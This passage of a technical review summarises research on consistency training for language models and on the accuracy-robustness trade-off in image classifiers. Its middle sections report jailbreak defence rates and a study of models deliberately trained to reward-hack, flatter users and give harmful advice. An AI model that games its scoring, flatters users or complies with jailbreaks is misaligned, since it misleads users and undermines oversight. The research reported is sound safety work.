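Across 11 datasets with 4 to 15 formats each, the method raised the average agreement of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, from 66.9% to 78.5%. The average F1 score, a measure of classification quality from 0 to 100, rose from 47.5 to 56.5. On a Llama model of similar size, agreement rose by 14.2 points and F1 by 8.0.

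Nearly all of this improvement came from the majority vote. Training on the majority answer without the KL step raised agreement by 11.7 points and F1 by 8.4. An earlier method, swarm distillation, pulls the predictions from different prompt formats towards each other, regardless of which answer has the majority. It slightly lowered agreement and raised F1 by only 1.4 points.

The benefits carried over to other data. Hejabi and colleagues trained on one dataset and tested on another for 80 such pairs, and F1 rose in 74 of them. Agreement also rose on formats left out of training, and generally rose further when they trained on more formats. All the formats were ordinary templates, not adversarial ones, and the models had only three billion parameters.

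The vote can also be wrong. On WiC, a test of whether a word has the same sense in two sentences, the original Qwen model had an F1 score of only 11.5. Training raised its agreement from 85.0% to 87.0% but lowered its F1 to 10.0.

Translation is a more demanding form of rewording. *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency* (2026) used reinforcement learning to make models give consistent answers in English and Chinese. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, agreement between the two languages rose from 84.7% to 86.9% for one model and from 87.7% to 89.2% for another. Accuracy also rose in both languages, by 0.8 to 3.2 points.

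### Correcting the model's current answers

BCT records the clean answers once and trains on that fixed set. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, argue that the model then tends to memorise the wording of those answers. In their alternative, OPCT, the model in training answers the prompt with the cue, and a fixed copy of the original model scores that answer given the clean prompt. For each token, the training signal is

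log p(token | prompt with cue) − log p₀(token | clean prompt),

where p is the probability from the model in training and p₀ the probability from the fixed copy. Averaged over the model's own answers, this is the KL divergence between the two.

Suppose the cue favours answer C. With the cue, the model gives C a probability of 0.6 and D 0.4. The fixed copy, which doesn't see the cue, gives them 0.1 and 0.9. If the model picks C, the signal is log(0.6/0.1) = 1.79, which pushes C's probability down. If it picks D, the signal is log(0.4/0.9) = −0.81, which pushes D's probability up. The average signal is 0.75, and it falls to zero once the cue no longer makes a difference. Because the model generates new answers at every step, the correction always applies to its current mistakes, but training takes more computation than BCT.

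When MMLU questions included a wrong suggested answer, three open models chose it 15.4% of the time on average. BCT reduced this to 11.2% and OPCT to 8.1%. The training questions had the same format as the test questions, so the experiment doesn't show how well either method handles other forms of sycophancy.

Both methods reduced the success rate of a fixed set of jailbreaks from 32–38% to at most 4%. Han and colleagues then tuned an attack to each trained model separately. These attacks succeeded on 97% of harmful requests against the original models, about 5% after BCT and at most about 1% after OPCT. BCT did worst on the smallest model, where 12% of the attacks succeeded. The paper's abstract gives a lower average defence rate for BCT, 87%, which conflicts with these results. The test used only 100 requests, so differences of a few percentage points are uncertain.

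OPCT's clearest advantage was that it preserved other abilities better. Jailbreak training with BCT reduced the accuracy of gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, to single digits on tests of science, mathematics and following instructions, while OPCT preserved much more of it. After sycophancy training, the model lost between 15 and 35 points with BCT and at most about 7 with OPCT. Irpan and colleagues had found that BCT caused almost no loss of MMLU accuracy in Gemma and Gemini, so the damage depends heavily on the model and the training set-up.

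The same procedure can also teach a model to use information it already has. Han and colleagues gave a relevant safety fact to the fixed copy but not to the model in training. For example, a parent might ask for a snack recipe with whole cherry tomatoes for a 20-month-old, and only the fixed copy would be given the fact that these are a choking hazard. On safety topics left out of training, OPCT did better than training on fixed answers for two models and equally well for a third. One of the three became more cautious with harmless questions.

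### Where in the network to enforce agreement

Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, tried matching two other parts of the network. A transformer alternates attention layers with MLP layers, which process each token separately. MLPCT penalises the angle between the values computed inside the MLP layers for the clean and altered prompts. AttCT uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence to compare the attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on the others.

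AttCT and MLPCT both reduced sycophancy more than BCT did. Across five models, a biasing cue kept 2% of its original effect on held-out prompts after AttCT and 19% after MLPCT. AttCT did best against jailbreaks, though not clearly better than ACT.

Matching internal states fails when the harmful influence lies outside the text the two prompts share. In some attacks, the added text comes after the prompt, so the model's internal states on the prompt are identical with and without it. The three internal methods have nothing to correct in these cases, but BCT reduced the effect of these attacks to zero.

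A similar problem arose in long conversations, where Gemma models start to produce text that resembles distress after users repeatedly reject their answers. BCT almost eliminated this, but the internal methods made it worse. Gautam and colleagues therefore recommend internal matching when an added cue causes the problem, and BCT when the problem develops over the course of the reply.

They also tested whether training against one problem helps with others. The table shows results for Gemma 3 27B, and lower values are better in every column. Sycophancy is measured relative to the original model, and a separate model rated frustration from 0 to 10.

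| Training | Sycophancy | Jailbreak success | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 49% | 4.50 |
| MLPCT on sycophancy | 0.04 | 47% | 5.91 |
| BCT on jailbreaks | 0.42 | 51% | 0.81 |
| BCT on frustration | 0.94 | 87% | 0.54 |

Jailbreak training more than halved sycophancy, even though it included no sycophantic prompts. But frustration training raised the success rate of jailbreaks from 49% to 87%. Gautam and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to stay calm and keep helping under pressure, which is the wrong response to a dangerous request.

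Gautam and colleagues' jailbreak training did not reduce jailbreaks, although Irpan and colleagues had used BCT to cut the jailbreak success rate on ClearHarm from 76.4% to 11.0% in a model of the same name and size. The two studies used different attacks and training data, and Gautam and colleagues trained only small add-on matrices in the attention layers. The effect of BCT on jailbreaks may therefore depend on details that neither study isolated.

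### When the shared answer is wrong

The main objection to consistency training is that a model's answers can be consistent and still wrong. For example, training on the majority vote of five independent answers would improve a model that answers badly 30% of the time, because the majority is bad only 16% of the time. The same training would worsen a model that answers badly 70% of the time, because its majority is bad 84% of the time.

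Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested this on 108 models that they had deliberately trained to misbehave. They started from seven open models with between 7 and 70 billion parameters and gave each trained version one of four faults:

- reward hacking, in which the model exploits flaws in how a task is scored;
- emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of harmful advice leads to harmful behaviour on other topics;
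- reliance on a misleading pattern in restaurant reviews;
- sycophancy, in which the model confirms a user's wrong arithmetic.

They then applied BCT, ACT and five methods in which the model generates its own training answers, for example by choosing its most confident answer, revising a draft, or keeping only answers that agree across formats. The table shows how often the fault became rarer across all seven methods, and the average change in its rate for ACT and BCT.

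| Fault | Runs with improvement | Change with ACT | Change with BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 63% | −55.2 points | −48.5 points |
| Emergent misalignment | 72% | −17.2 points | −17.5 points |
| Misleading pattern | 50% | +9.5 points | −13.2 points |
| Sycophancy | 25% | +18.8 points | +10.0 points |

The methods generally reduced reward hacking and emergent misalignment but increased sycophancy. The results varied widely between runs, and BCT's effect on sycophancy could be due to chance, since sycophancy fell in 35% of its runs.

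Africa and Mani attribute the difference to how stable each fault is. Reward hacking took many forms, such as repeating a question to inflate a count or guessing the test cases, while sycophantic answers followed a fixed pattern of approval and praise. When two models of different sizes answered the same prompts, the KL divergence between their answers was about ten times larger for reward hacking than for sycophancy. Consistency training can reinforce a habit that survives every change of prompt or sampling method, because the habit looks like consistency.

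Africa and Mani also tried to find out which training step caused the changes. They proved that choosing the highest-scoring of several answers makes a fault more common if higher-scoring answers are more likely to show it, and less common if they are less likely to. In most cases, however, the score was a poor predictor of the fault. In one test, the share of bad answers stayed between 47% and 56% across the range of scores. Training on a single answer reduced reward hacking about as much as training on the highest-scoring of several. They conclude that the main cause is the shift in the kind of answers the model trains on, though they do not claim a complete explanation.

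Training on one plain answer per prompt barely changed sycophancy (−0.7 points), while choosing the most confident answer raised it by 4.2 points and revising a draft raised it by 7.8. Selection and revision therefore seem to matter for sycophancy, even though they explain little about reward hacking.

These results are compatible with those of Irpan and colleagues, who started with models that usually behaved well on clean prompts and removed training examples where the models did not. Africa and Mani started with models whose clean answers often already contained the fault. The increase also came mainly from base models, which have not yet learned to follow instructions. On average, sycophancy rose by 19.8 points in base Llama models but barely changed in the instruction-tuned versions (−0.2 points). The risk is therefore greatest when developers apply consistency training before other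 safety training.

For all the faults, consistency training also made models more likely to comply with harmful requests. On a separate test of such compliance, scored from 0 to 1, the average rose from 0.003 to 0.113 after training, and the score rose in 489 of 494 runs. Other fine-tuning might have had a similar effect, but the increase shows that a model can improve on one fault while becoming less safe in general.

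### The case for optimising self-consistency

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, still argue that developers should train for consistency directly. Ordinary training scores each answer separately, and a sycophantic answer can look reasonable until one sees that the model told another user the opposite. They propose to maximise

ordinary objective + λ × average of φ(x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂),

where y₁ and y₂ are the model's answers to the related prompts x₁ and x₂. The function φ is 0 if the answers fit together and −1 if they do not. Fitting together need not mean being the same. A model that accepts "the meeting is on Monday" should reject "the meeting is on Tuesday". Pres and colleagues argue that checking whether two answers are compatible is usually easier than writing the correct one, so a language model could do the checking.

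They acknowledge that a model can avoid contradictions by giving vague or overly cautious answers, and that strict consistency can do harm where the answer should depend on context. Some forms of consistency also require outside facts. For example, a model's stated confidence should match how often it is right, which can't be determined from its answers alone. They recommend combining the consistency term with ordinary training for helpful and specific answers, rather than aiming for perfect consistency.

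That combination should discourage vague answers, but it may not prevent sycophancy if the ordinary training also rewards agreement. Pres and colleagues note that training on human preferences can make models sycophantic. Africa and Mani found some evidence of this when they chose the training answers using a separate reward model, trained to predict which answers people prefer. Reward hacking and emergent misalignment fell, but sycophancy still rose.

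## Must a smoother model be less accurate?

A smoother model doesn't have to be less accurate, but with current methods it usually is. For some artificial data, no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust. Photographs may be different, because people recognise them accurately even after tiny changes. Even so, in a comparison of 186 adversarially trained models, average accuracy on clean images was 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points lower than that of ordinary models with similar architectures. A shortage of training data seems to be a major cause of poor robustness. On CIFAR-10, each doubling of the data added about five percentage points to certified robust accuracy.

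### Data that force a trade-off

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs a two-class problem with one reliable feature and many weak ones. The label is 1 or −1. The reliable feature equals the label 95% of the time and has the opposite sign otherwise. Each weak feature is a random number with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of η times the label, where η is small. With 10,000 weak features and η = 0.03, one weak feature alone is nearly useless. But for label 1, the average of the weak features has a mean of 0.03 and a standard deviation of 0.01, so its sign gives the right label 99.9% of the time.

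An attacker who can change every feature by 0.06 can move the mean of the weak features from 0.03 to −0.03. The weak features then look exactly like those of the other class, and a classifier that averages them is right only 0.1% of the time. The same change hardly affects the reliable feature, so a classifier that uses only that feature is 95% accurate with or without the attack.

No classifier can combine the two advantages, because it cannot distinguish an attacked input from an ordinary one. In ordinary data, the reliable feature and the weak ones point to different labels about 5% of the time, and the weak ones are right in those cases. Under attack they conflict about 95% of the time, and the reliable feature is right. A classifier that follows the reliable feature in a fifth of all conflicts loses 0.05 × 0.2, or one percentage point, of clean accuracy, and its robust accuracy is 0.95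 × 0.2, or 19%. Tsipras and colleagues proved that 99% clean accuracy allows at most 19% robust accuracy, and 96% allows at most 76%. More data would not help, because the limit applies even to a classifier built with exact knowledge of the distribution.

Zhang and colleagues, who developed TRADES, gave a simpler example. The inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the label alternates in strips of width ε. The most accurate classifier follows the strips and makes no errors on clean inputs. But every input is within ε of a strip with the other label, so an attacker who can move inputs by up to ε can flip every prediction, giving a robust error of 1. A classifier that always answers "positive" has an error of 1/2 both on clean inputs and under attack.

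The strips example is less worrying than it looks, because it allows perturbations that are too large for the task. Moving an input into the next strip also changes its correct label. The example with weak features doesn't have this flaw, since the attack leaves the reliable feature nearly unchanged.

### Are real images far enough apart?

If two images with different labels are less than 2ε apart, no classifier can be right everywhere within ε of both. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) measures how close images with different labels come to each other in four datasets, using the l-infinity norm.

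| Dataset | Attack budget | Twice the budget | Closest pair within the training set | Closest test and training images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet (some of the classes) | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

All the distances exceed twice the budget if we exclude a handful of very noisy images and duplicates with conflicting labels. They would also exceed twice the larger budgets common for MNIST (0.3) and ImageNet (4/255).

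Yang and colleagues then constructed a classifier that is perfectly accurate and robust whenever the classes are at least 2r apart. It scores each class by the distance from the input to the nearest member of that class, divided by r, and predicts the class with the smallest score.

1. Moving the input changes its distance to any class by at most the length of the move, so each score has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/r.
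2. For a member of class y, the score for y is 0 and every other score is at least 2.
3. A move shorter than r raises the score for y by less than 1 and lowers each of the others by less than 1, so the score for y remains the smallest.

For the distances in the CIFAR-10 training set, r is 0.106. An attack of size 0.031 on a photograph of a cat leaves it within 0.031 of the cat images and at least 0.181 from every other class.

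This classifier needs the distance to every possible cat, including those missing from the training set. If it can use only the training images, it becomes a nearest-neighbour classifier. A new photograph of a cat may be at least 0.220 from every lorry in the training set and still be closer to one of those lorries than to any of the training cats. The classifier's existence therefore doesn't mean that training can find it, and the same is true of the function that Huster and colleagues built.

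The measurements also don't show whether the underlying classes overlap. In the example with 10,000 weak features, the classes overlap, but in a sample of 50,000 inputs, any two would almost certainly differ by more than 4 in at least one feature, far more than the attack size of 0.06. The sample would look well separated, even though no classifier can be both accurate and robust on new inputs. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their result is about whole distributions, while their measurements are of finite datasets. They argue that if very similar images of different classes exist, they are too rare to appear in the test sets. This argument works better against the strips example than against the one with weak features.

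### Why robust classifiers are harder to learn

Human vision is more direct evidence that a classifier can be both accurate and robust. Prach and Lampert (2024) start from this evidence in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* and propose that models need more data to be both. Tsipras and colleagues are more cautious about the human example. They note that people are less accurate than neural networks on some benchmarks, possibly because the networks use fragile features that people ignore.

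Prach and Lampert proved that robust learning can be practically impossible even when a perfect robust classifier exists. For a training set of 50,000 examples, their construction works as follows:

- An input has 22 strong features, each 1 or −1, which allow about 4.2 million combinations.
- An arbitrary table assigns a label to each combination.
- A 23rd feature is a tiny copy of the label, such as 0.01 or −0.01.

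Ordinary learning is easy, because the sign of the last feature always gives the label. A robust classifier also exists, because looking up the strong features in the table works for any change smaller than 1. But the training set covers at most 1.2% of the table. Once an attacker sets the last feature to zero, the learner has to guess the label of nearly every new input, so its robust accuracy is below 51% on average. Each additional strong feature doubles the size of the table, so the data needed grows exponentially.

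CIFAR-10 resembles this example to some extent. Prach and Lampert ranked directions in the space of images from strongest to weakest by how much the images vary along them. After they removed the 512 strongest directions, only about 2% of the variation remained, yet an ordinary network trained on the remainder reached about 85% accuracy. The weakest 1,024 of the 3,072 directions contain 0.02% of the variation, too little for any robust classifier to use, but an ordinary network still reached 39% accuracy with them. A network trained on only the 16 strongest directions, which contain 72% of the variation, fitted over 99% of the training images but classified only 43% of the test images correctly.

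They also built a dataset from the 16 strongest directions and the faint ones, leaving out those in between. Ordinary training reached 86% accuracy on it, while robust training reached a CRA of 35%. Real images therefore contain faint features that help accuracy but robust classifiers have to give up, as in the example of Tsipras and colleagues.

Robust networks fit their training data much better than new data, as the work on robust overfitting also found. In Yang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiments, an adversarially trained network classified about 93% of training images correctly under ten steps of PGD, but only 43.5% of test images. On clean images, the figures were 99.8% and 83.5%. Prach and Lampert trained a network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 that certified almost all CIFAR-10 training images at an l2 radius of 1, but it did much worse on test images. Since both networks fit their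 training data well, a lack of capacity cannot explain their worse results on test images.

Yang and colleagues tried to narrow the gap with dropout. For TRADES with a weight of 6, dropout raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 test images under PGD from 48.6% to 52.3%, while clean accuracy stayed at about 84.5%. For plain adversarial training, it raised clean accuracy by 1.7 points and left accuracy under PGD about the same. These tests did not use AutoAttack, so gradient masking could account for some of the gain.

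Low sensitivity alone did not ensure high accuracy under attack either. Yang and colleagues searched around each test image for the largest rate of change in the scores. These rates averaged 426 for the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, 28.5 for a network with a gradient penalty and 26.2 for the adversarially trained one. The last two networks were about equally sensitive, but the gradient-penalty network had only 21.3% accuracy under the PGD attack, about half that of the adversarially trained network.

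### A limit on slope does not limit the boundary

Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) show in *Pay attention to your loss* that a Lipschitz bound does not restrict which classifications a network can make. Dividing a network's scores by its Lipschitz constant gives a function with a constant of 1 and exactly the same predictions.

They also proved that for almost any division of the inputs into two classes, some function with a Lipschitz constant of 1 has the right sign everywhere, such as the signed distance to the boundary. One bounded network learned the outline of a Koch snowflake, a curve with corners at ever smaller scales. Another fitted random labels on CIFAR-100 with 99.96% accuracy. The bound limits how steeply the scores rise on either side of the boundary, but not the boundary's shape.

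The training loss decides how the network uses its limited slope. Suppose all inputs lie at four points on a line, and the two classes are equally common:

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of class A | 60% | – | 40% | – |
| Share of class B | – | 40% | – | 60% |
| Zigzag score | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Straight score | −1.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

A negative score means class A and a positive score means class B. Neither score changes by more than 1 per unit of distance. The zigzag classifies every input correctly, with a certified radius of 0.5. The straight score classifies only 60% of inputs correctly, but its certified radius for those is 1.5. At a required radius of 1, the zigzag has a CRA of 0% and the straight score has a CRA of 60%. The average margin, counting wrong answers as negative, is 0.5 for the zigzag and 0.7 for the straight score, so a loss that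 rewards a higher average margin is lower for the straight score.

Béthune and colleagues showed that the usual classification loss approaches this average-margin loss at very high temperatures, that is, when the scores are multiplied by a very small number before computing the loss. They argue that the default multiplier of 1 partly explains the poor reputation of bounded networks. With a better setting, a small bounded network reached 88.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 validation images. Prach and Lampert trained one bounded architecture with different losses and reached either 93.2% clean accuracy or a CRA of 61.7% at 36/255, but not both.

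### The law of robustness

Network size may impose another limit. A model with n adjustable parameters can usually fit n training labels. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that fitting noisy labels smoothly takes far more. With n examples, d input dimensions and p parameters, the Lipschitz constant must be at least of order

√(nd / p).

A constant that does not grow with the dimension therefore requires about nd parameters, or d times as many as fitting alone.

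The theorem makes three assumptions:

- The network's function changes smoothly with its parameters, and the parameters are not astronomically large.
- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, or come from a mixture of distributions that do. This means that any function with a small Lipschitz constant takes nearly the same value on most inputs. Gaussian data in many dimensions have this property.
- The labels contain noise, and the network fits them more closely than the noise level.

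To illustrate the last assumption, suppose the correct labels are 1 and −1 and a random 5% of them have the wrong sign. The best possible prediction is 0.9 or −0.9, with a mean squared error of 0.19. The law applies only to networks whose training error is below 0.19, meaning they have started to fit the wrong labels. Without noise, a smooth function might fit the labels perfectly, and no such bound could hold.

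The proof idea is short if one ignores constants and logarithms and takes the labels to be random, each 1 or −1:

1. Choose one function with Lipschitz constant L before seeing the data. By isoperimetry, its values cluster around an average, so it can't often be near 1 and also often near −1. For at least one label, the chance of a match is at most about exp(−d/L²).
2. If both labels are common, the chance that this function fits all n examples is at most about exp(−nd/L²).
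3. A network with p parameters can represent roughly exp(p) noticeably different functions. The chance that any of them fits is at most about exp(p − nd/L²).
4. This chance is tiny unless L² is at least about nd/p.

MNIST has 60,000 training images with 784 pixels each, so nd is about 47 million. The formula gives 28 for a network with 60,000 parameters, 3.2 for one with 4.7 million, and 1 for one with 47 million. These numbers show how the bound scales, not the actual Lipschitz constants. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) gives a version with explicit constants that divides the formula by 512 and then by further factors, so the guaranteed minimum Lipschitz constant for the smallest network would be below 0.06.

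Bubeck and Sellke also compared the law with experiments, in what they call a highly speculative discussion. MNIST images have 784 pixels but vary in far fewer independent ways. With an effective dimension between 15 and 150, nd is between about one and ten million. In Mądry and colleagues' experiments, robust accuracy on MNIST jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at around three million. The same reasoning suggests that robust ImageNet models need 10 to 100 billion parameters, far more than the two billion in the largest LipNeXt model.

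Later work relaxed the assumptions. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) extends the law to data without isoperimetry, and *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* covers networks with several outputs and training examples that depend on one another.

The law restricts networks that fit the noise in their training labels. A network can be accurate on new images without fitting that noise, so the law does not prove that smooth networks must be less accurate. Bubeck and Sellke point out that stopping training when the training error reaches the noise level could avoid the restriction. The law also sets only a minimum steepness, so a large network can still be very steep. Prach and Lampert found that networks already fit the CIFAR-10 training images robustly, which suggests that size is not the main obstacle there, although larger training sets would need larger networks.

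### What robustness has cost in practice

Papers on robust models usually report clean and robust accuracy, but not the clean accuracy that the same architecture reaches with ordinary training. Bunzel's *VanillaBench* provides this baseline for 186 adversarially trained models from a public leaderboard. The gaps below are average differences in clean accuracy, in percentage points.

| Test | Models | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Gap to matched models | Gap, exact matches only |
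|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, l2, 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | −3.5 | −4.0 |
| CIFAR-10, l-infinity, 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | −7.6 | −7.9 |
| ImageNet, l-infinity, 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | −8.5 | −8.5 |
| CIFAR-100, l-infinity, 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | −17.5 | −14.0 |

Bunzel found a match for 184 models, but for 94 of them he had to use a related architecture, such as the smaller WideResNet-40-8 for WideResNet-70-16. Using only the exact matches reduces the CIFAR-100 gap by 3.5 points and leaves the others nearly unchanged. About a quarter of the CIFAR models in the l-infinity tests also trained on additional data, which may hide part of the loss of accuracy.

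The accuracy gaps are much larger when robust models are compared with the best ordinary model of any architecture, ranging from 7.7 points on CIFAR-10 in l2 to 29.5 on CIFAR-100. Much of that difference comes from better architectures and more data, so the matched comparison is a better estimate of how much accuracy is lost to robust training.

Some models on the leaderboard use TRADES or another consistency loss, while others use plain adversarial training or combine several techniques. The averages therefore measure the drop in accuracy from robust training in general, and do not isolate the effect of a consistency loss or a Lipschitz limit.

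Within one set-up, training for more robustness usually lowers clean accuracy, as the TRADES weights showed. On the leaderboard's CIFAR-10 l-infinity test, however, the ten most robust models average 93.7% clean accuracy, compared with 87.5% for all 98 models. On ImageNet, the average clean accuracy of new robust models rose from 62.6% in 2019 to 77.4% in 2024. Better architectures, data and training have improved both robustness and clean accuracy, so the amount of accuracy now lost to robustness is not fixed.

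Combining a robust classifier with an ordinary one can reduce the loss of accuracy. MixedNUTS does this and has the highest clean accuracy in the CIFAR-10 l-infinity test, 95.2%.

Robust training can improve clean accuracy when data are scarce. Tsipras and colleagues trained networks on subsets of different sizes and found that adversarial training helped with few examples, especially on MNIST, but with more examples it gave lower clean accuracy than ordinary training. With little data, learning to ignore small changes works like data augmentation. Once there are enough examples for an ordinary network to learn the faint features, the robust network is less accurate because it ignores them.

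### What more data and computation buy

Prach and Lampert measured the effect of dataset size by training bounded networks on subsets of CIFAR-10. They made proportionally more passes over smaller subsets to keep computation constant. Each doubling of the data raised CRA at 36/255 by about five points. If the trend continued, 16 times as much data would add about 20 points. The trend can't continue indefinitely, because accuracy cannot exceed 100%, and on MNIST the curve had already flattened. Increasing computation without adding data helped much less.

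Given enough training time, a convolutional network and a plain fully connected one had similar CRA at each dataset size, although convolutions are a large advantage in ordinary image classification. This supports the view that data matter more than architecture for robust training, at least at this scale.

Generated images can supply some of the missing data, as they did for LipNeXt. Prach and Lampert found that the trend they had measured extended to such images.

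Brau and colleagues describe a study by Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) of how adversarial training scales. Its largest CIFAR-10 model used 300 million generated images and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations, and reached 74% robust accuracy. The fitted trend levels off near 90%, and reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, roughly a billion times as many. Such a long extrapolation is uncertain, and it assumes training methods stay the same. The best result in Bunzel's list is only about one point above the 74%, and comes from a technique that modifies a network after training.
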